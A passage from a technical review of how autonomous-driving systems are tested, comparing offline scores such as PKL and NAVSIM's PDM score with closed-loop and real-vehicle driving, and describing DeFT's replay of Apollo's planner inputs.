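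Several recent experiments with real vehicles measure perception or network outputs instead of driving. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) runs attacked networks on live vehicle data, but the networks' outputs never reach the steering, so this is still offline testing. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a few tests on a physical vehicle in which perception got worse, as the researchers expected from their simulations. In outdoor trials for *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a 60 by 40 centimetre mirror made a traffic cone disappear from the lidar data of a parked car.

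Other studies let the system drive and compare its performance in reality and simulation. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system completed all three runs of a scenario in reality but failed all three in an ordinary simulation. It completed all three again when the simulator used images reconstructed from the real scene, which suggests that the artificial images caused the failures. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) used a small vehicle. According to Stocco, the end-to-end system drove worse in simulation than in reality, while the modular system drove better in simulation.

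The closest full-size comparison of offline scores and driving is an older study, *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022), which tested 11 steering networks on a Lexus on a narrow rally track in Estonia. Some networks used camera images and others images made from lidar data. The car drove a 4.3-kilometre section in both directions at 80% of a human driver's speed, and the team measured the average distance between interventions by the safety driver.

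Over 17 test drives, this distance correlated at −0.76 with the offline mean absolute error, so networks with larger errors generally needed an intervention sooner. The correlation is stronger than on the Passat, probably in part because the drives varied so widely, from about 250 metres per intervention to no interventions in more than 8 kilometres. Tampuu and colleagues also made their offline recordings on the same track, in a similar season and with similar sensor settings.

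Two of those settings were accidental perturbations. In some drives, the software swapped the red and blue channels of the camera images. In others, the lidar was in a different position from the one used in training. After the lidar moved, the offline errors of three networks rose from about 6° to between 7.5° and 9.6°, and the distance between interventions fell from at least 2.8 kilometres to less than 500 metres. An offline test with the lidar in its new position would have revealed this problem before the drive.

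Tampuu and colleagues also drove one lidar network along the section on two days. The safety driver intervened twice on the first day and not at all on the second, although the offline error was 6.05° for both drives. In two night drives with the same network, the driver intervened eight times and then three. If the Passat's results vary as much, a single completed run or collision would be weak evidence about a perturbation. The pattern across all 36 camera perturbations would be more reliable.

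## Offline scores designed to predict driving

An ordinary offline score gives a harmless error the same weight as a dangerous one of the same size. Researchers have tried to correct this while keeping most of the speed and repeatability of offline testing. They either add a simplified version of the rest of the driving system to the test or take the test inputs from a run of the full system.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

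*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes scoring an object detector by how much its errors change a planner's output. Philion and colleagues trained a neural planner on recorded traffic from nuScenes. The planner takes as input a map and the objects around the car over the past two seconds. For each moment in roughly the next four seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of a grid.

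The tester runs the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and compares the two predictions:

PKL = sum over future moments of Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects, and q(x) is its probability given the detected ones. PKL stands for planning KL-divergence, and KL-divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

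Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead and a car is parked 15 metres behind the test car. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the planner considers one future moment and only two positions, stopped before the pedestrian or further along the road.

| What the detector misses | Recall | Probability of stopping | Probability of driving on | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
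| The parked car behind | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The pedestrian ahead | 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 |

The last score is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), with natural logarithms. The two faulty detectors have the same recall, but only missing the pedestrian changes the plan.

PKL measures how much the plan changes, regardless of whether the change is dangerous. If the detector reported a pedestrian on a clear road, the two probabilities would swap and the PKL would again be 1.76, so a needless stop would count as much as driving into someone.

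When Philion and colleagues removed real objects from the detections, PKL rose more for objects that were close or moving fast, while the standard nuScenes score hardly changed. They also asked online workers which of two sets of faulty detections was more dangerous, using 75 scenes for which the two scores ranked the sets differently. The workers chose the set with the worse PKL in 79% of 730 responses, although some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task. The survey measured opinions about danger, so it doesn't show that a detector with a better PKL leads to safer driving.

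The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) says testers should compare such scores only if they come from the same planner, and should first verify that the planner works well. A company that uses its own planner for scoring would therefore have to rescore its old detectors whenever the planner changes.

### Four seconds of simulated driving

Many end-to-end networks produce no detections to weight, so the tester has to score the planned path. In the benchmark from *NAVSIM* (2024), a network receives real camera and lidar recordings and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along the path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The network receives no new images during those four seconds, so recorded images are enough.

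The result is the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

| Term | What it checks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC | The car causes no collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC | The car stays on the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress compared with what the rule-based planner could achieve safely | 0 to 1 |
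| TTC | The car never comes too close in time to a collision | 0 or 1 |
| C | Acceleration stays comfortable | 0 or 1 |

A path that makes 80% of the possible progress and passes every other check scores 11/12, or 0.92. If it brings the car too close to another vehicle without hitting it, the score falls to 0.50. If it takes the car off the road, the score is 0. Unlike the L2 error, the score doesn't penalise a safe path for differing from the human driver's.

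The NAVSIM team also removed scenes that were too easy. On the full dataset, a program that held the car's speed and direction constant scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human drivers. After the filtering, the program scored 22% and the humans 95%. A small network that used only the car's own motion and the navigation command scored about 66%, while every network with cameras scored over 83%. Networks of that small kind had done well on nuScenes.

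One test of whether the PDM score predicts driving ran 151 planners through 396 scenes in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. It compared each planner's PDM score with its closed-loop score over 15 seconds. The PDM score matched the closed-loop results better than a score based on distance from the human path, both overall and within each of the five types of planner. The match improved when the closed-loop runs lasted only four seconds, and when the planners updated their paths twice a second instead of ten times. Both changes reduce feedback in the closed-loop run.

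The planners in this comparison received the true positions of all objects and a detailed map, because nuPlan could not generate camera images. The correlation therefore doesn't show how well the PDM score predicts the effects of fog, an adversarial pattern or anything else that disrupts perception.

### Pseudo-simulation

A network tested in this way starts every scene from a position that a human driver reached, so the test can't show whether it recovers after drifting. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage to NAVSIM to address this. Before testing any network, they reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and render images from other positions near the point the human driver reached four seconds later. These positions are spaced every half metre up to 2 metres to either side of that point, and every 5 metres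 along the road.

The network first plans a path from the real images. It then plans another from each set of rendered images, and the positions closest to the end of its first path count most:

final score = s₁ × (Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ), where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here s₁ is the score for the real images, sᵢ is the score from rendered position i, and dᵢ is the distance from that position to the end of the first path. The team set σ² to 0.1.

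Suppose the first path scores 0.92 and ends 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 metres from three rendered positions. Measured in metres, these distances give weights of 0.82, 0.64 and 0.09. If the network scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0 from those positions, the weighted average is 0.73 and the final score is 0.92 × 0.73, or 0.67. The complete failure from the third position has little effect because the car would probably not have been there.

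Cao and colleagues compared this score with eight-second closed-loop runs of 83 planners in nuPlan. The correlation was 0.89, versus 0.83 for a single stage. Each scene needed an average of 13 plans instead of the 80 in a closed-loop run, although reconstructing a scene beforehand took one to two hours.

The 0.89 may overstate how well the score separates two good planners, because the 83 planners ranged from programs that never steer around anything to strong rule-based ones. The planners also received true object positions, as in the first NAVSIM study, so the rendered images did not affect the result.

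A separate experiment tested the images with a camera network, which scored 62.3 on the real images and 61.0 on images rendered from the same positions, so the rendering did little harm. The network scored 44.2 on images rendered from the shifted positions. It identified the road and vehicles almost equally well in both sets of rendered images, which suggests that it struggled with being away from the human's path.

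The second stage is still an approximation, because the nearest rendered position can be 2.5 metres along the road from the end of the network's path, and the network plans only once more before the test ends. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts how a real car drives.

### Checks against other simulators

Wang and colleagues, who found no reliable link between L2 error and driving score, also compared published PDM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA with traffic that reacts to the car. The rank correlation across eight end-to-end networks was 0.90, but with so few networks the true correlation could be as low as about 0.5. These networks use sensor data, so the comparison fills part of the gap left by the nuPlan studies.

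UniAD, which had the lowest L2 error in the earlier comparison, came last of the eight on both the PDM score and the closed-loop score. The two rankings differed most clearly on SafeDrive, which came third on the PDM score but fifth in closed loop. It was best at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but made less progress than the two networks with higher PDM scores. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower closed-loop rank to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that slow driving is reported separately in the version of the driving score they used, so the cause remains uncertain.

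*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) tested end-to-end networks on 269 turns at junctions in three simulators that reconstruct real streets. Four of the networks had NAVSIM scores between 88.6 and 91.7, and 86% to 95% of their planned turns passed a strict check on NAVSIM. When these four drove the turns in closed loop, only 9% to 68% of their turns passed, depending on the network and simulator, even under a looser rule. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100% of the time.

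Small errors in direction inside the junction explain many of the failures. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° as it entered a junction, three networks failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. In another experiment, they corrected each planned path for the car's error in direction, which was typically less than 2°. This fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while corrections in a random direction fixed three.

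The NAVSIM scores in this study probably don't reflect the full two-stage test. Gao and colleagues list a score of 90.1 for the network DrivoR, but it scored 54.5 on Cao and colleagues' official leaderboard of difficult scenes in March 2026. The higher score most likely comes from testing on the original, easier scenes without the second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage. The two-stage test may therefore predict failed turns better than the comparison suggests.

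Results also differ between simulators. The network WA-JEPA passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another, so no offline score could have predicted both results.

### Replaying what the planner received

NAVSIM and pseudo-simulation estimate which situations a driving system might reach. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead run the full system in simulation, reconstruct the inputs its planning module received, and replay them to that module alone. They developed the method for Apollo.

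A practical problem with simulated tests is that the same scenario can end differently each time. In one scenario, Apollo sometimes turned across a waiting car and hit it, but avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. Apollo's modules run at the same time and exchange messages, and small timing differences change which messages the planner has when it makes a decision. The planner itself always produces the same path from the same inputs.

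A recording of the messages shows when each module sent them, but not which ones the planner had read. DeFT infers this from the timing. Suppose a prediction of other vehicles' movements triggers the planner at 100 milliseconds, the planner sends a path at 320, and messages giving the car's position go out at 90, 110 and 330. The last is too late to affect the path. DeFT picks a possible reading time between 100 and 320 milliseconds and favours the newest message sent before then. It never uses a message older than the one it used for the previous path.

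DeFT then runs the planner on the reconstructed inputs and compares the new path with the original. It reproduced 97% of the paths exactly (224,888 of 231,463), while rerunning the full simulation reproduced an average of 0.5% (1,116).

Eight scenario generators produced 6,158 scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision. Each rerun of the full system repeated between 564 and 598 of those collisions, and only 471 occurred in all nine reruns. No car moves in a DeFT test, so a collision counts as reproduced if the planner again chooses the path that led to it. By that measure, DeFT reproduced all 658 collisions every time.

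The average time needed to reproduce a failure fell by 44% to 78%, depending on the generator, mostly because a simulation no longer had to be repeated until the collision happened again. Huai and colleagues exclude the time needed to reconstruct the inputs from these figures. For the seven generators with published reconstruction times, adding the average times would shrink the reduction to roughly 19% to 71% the first time an engineer reproduces a failure. Later replays would not require reconstructing the inputs again.

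### Why replay works, and what it can't find

DeFT's inputs come from the system's own drive, so they include the effects of its earlier decisions, unlike the images in Ul Haq and colleagues' offline tests. For example, if Apollo has driven up beside a waiting car in the wrong lane, the replayed input also places it there. The known collision also solves the oracle problem, because the tester knows which path was dangerous.

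For the same reason, DeFT can't discover a failure that no full run has reached. If none of the scenario generators puts a cyclist behind a turning lorry, DeFT has no recorded inputs from that situation to replay. With DeFT, closed-loop tests take less work to repeat, but someone still has to run them first.

A repaired planner also needs new simulations. DeFT counts a fault as fixed once the planner no longer produces the old path, but the new path could lead to a different collision. After the planner's first changed decision, the recorded inputs show the car in places that the repaired version might never reach. Recordings of a human driver have the same weakness.

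DeFT also tests only the planner. If the detector missed a pedestrian in the original run, the pedestrian will be missing from the replayed inputs, and the planner may respond to those inputs correctly.

### Component tests in industry

The NAVSIM team urges developers to supplement these offline scores with closed-loop tests in simulators such as CARLA, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one score from real recordings and one from a closed-loop test with reacting traffic. With DeFT, developers can turn a collision from a full simulation into a quick test to run after each change to the planner.

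Companies seldom publish how they combine such tests. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at one car maker, who proposed 12 open questions about testing. Five of the practitioners rated the questions from 1 to 5 for importance. These were the five highest-rated:

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| How does the choice between an end-to-end and a modular design affect testing? | 4.4 |
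| How can a company argue that it has tested an end-to-end system completely? | 4.4 |
| How can engineers establish that a simulation is credible? | 4.2 |
| How can they adapt methods such as unit testing to end-to-end systems? | 4.0 |
| How can they reuse safety evidence after updating a network? | 3.8 |

Unit testing checks each small part of a program separately. A modular stack has natural places to do this, such as the messages that DeFT records, but an end-to-end network may have none. Even for systems with separate parts, *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) concludes from research papers and interviews that unit and component tests are not enough when the behaviour depends on learned data.

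Completeness matters most when a company has to justify releasing a car. Two international standards are relevant to that decision. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but performs inadequately, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles.

The 2026 review found little research to help with the two top-rated questions. Song and colleagues selected 17 of 1,389 papers as relevant. Sixteen describe ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and only one addresses completeness. The practitioners thought one of the sixteen methods, CoCoMagic, could help them check software updates. It looks for scenarios in which a new version of a driving system behaves worse than the old one.
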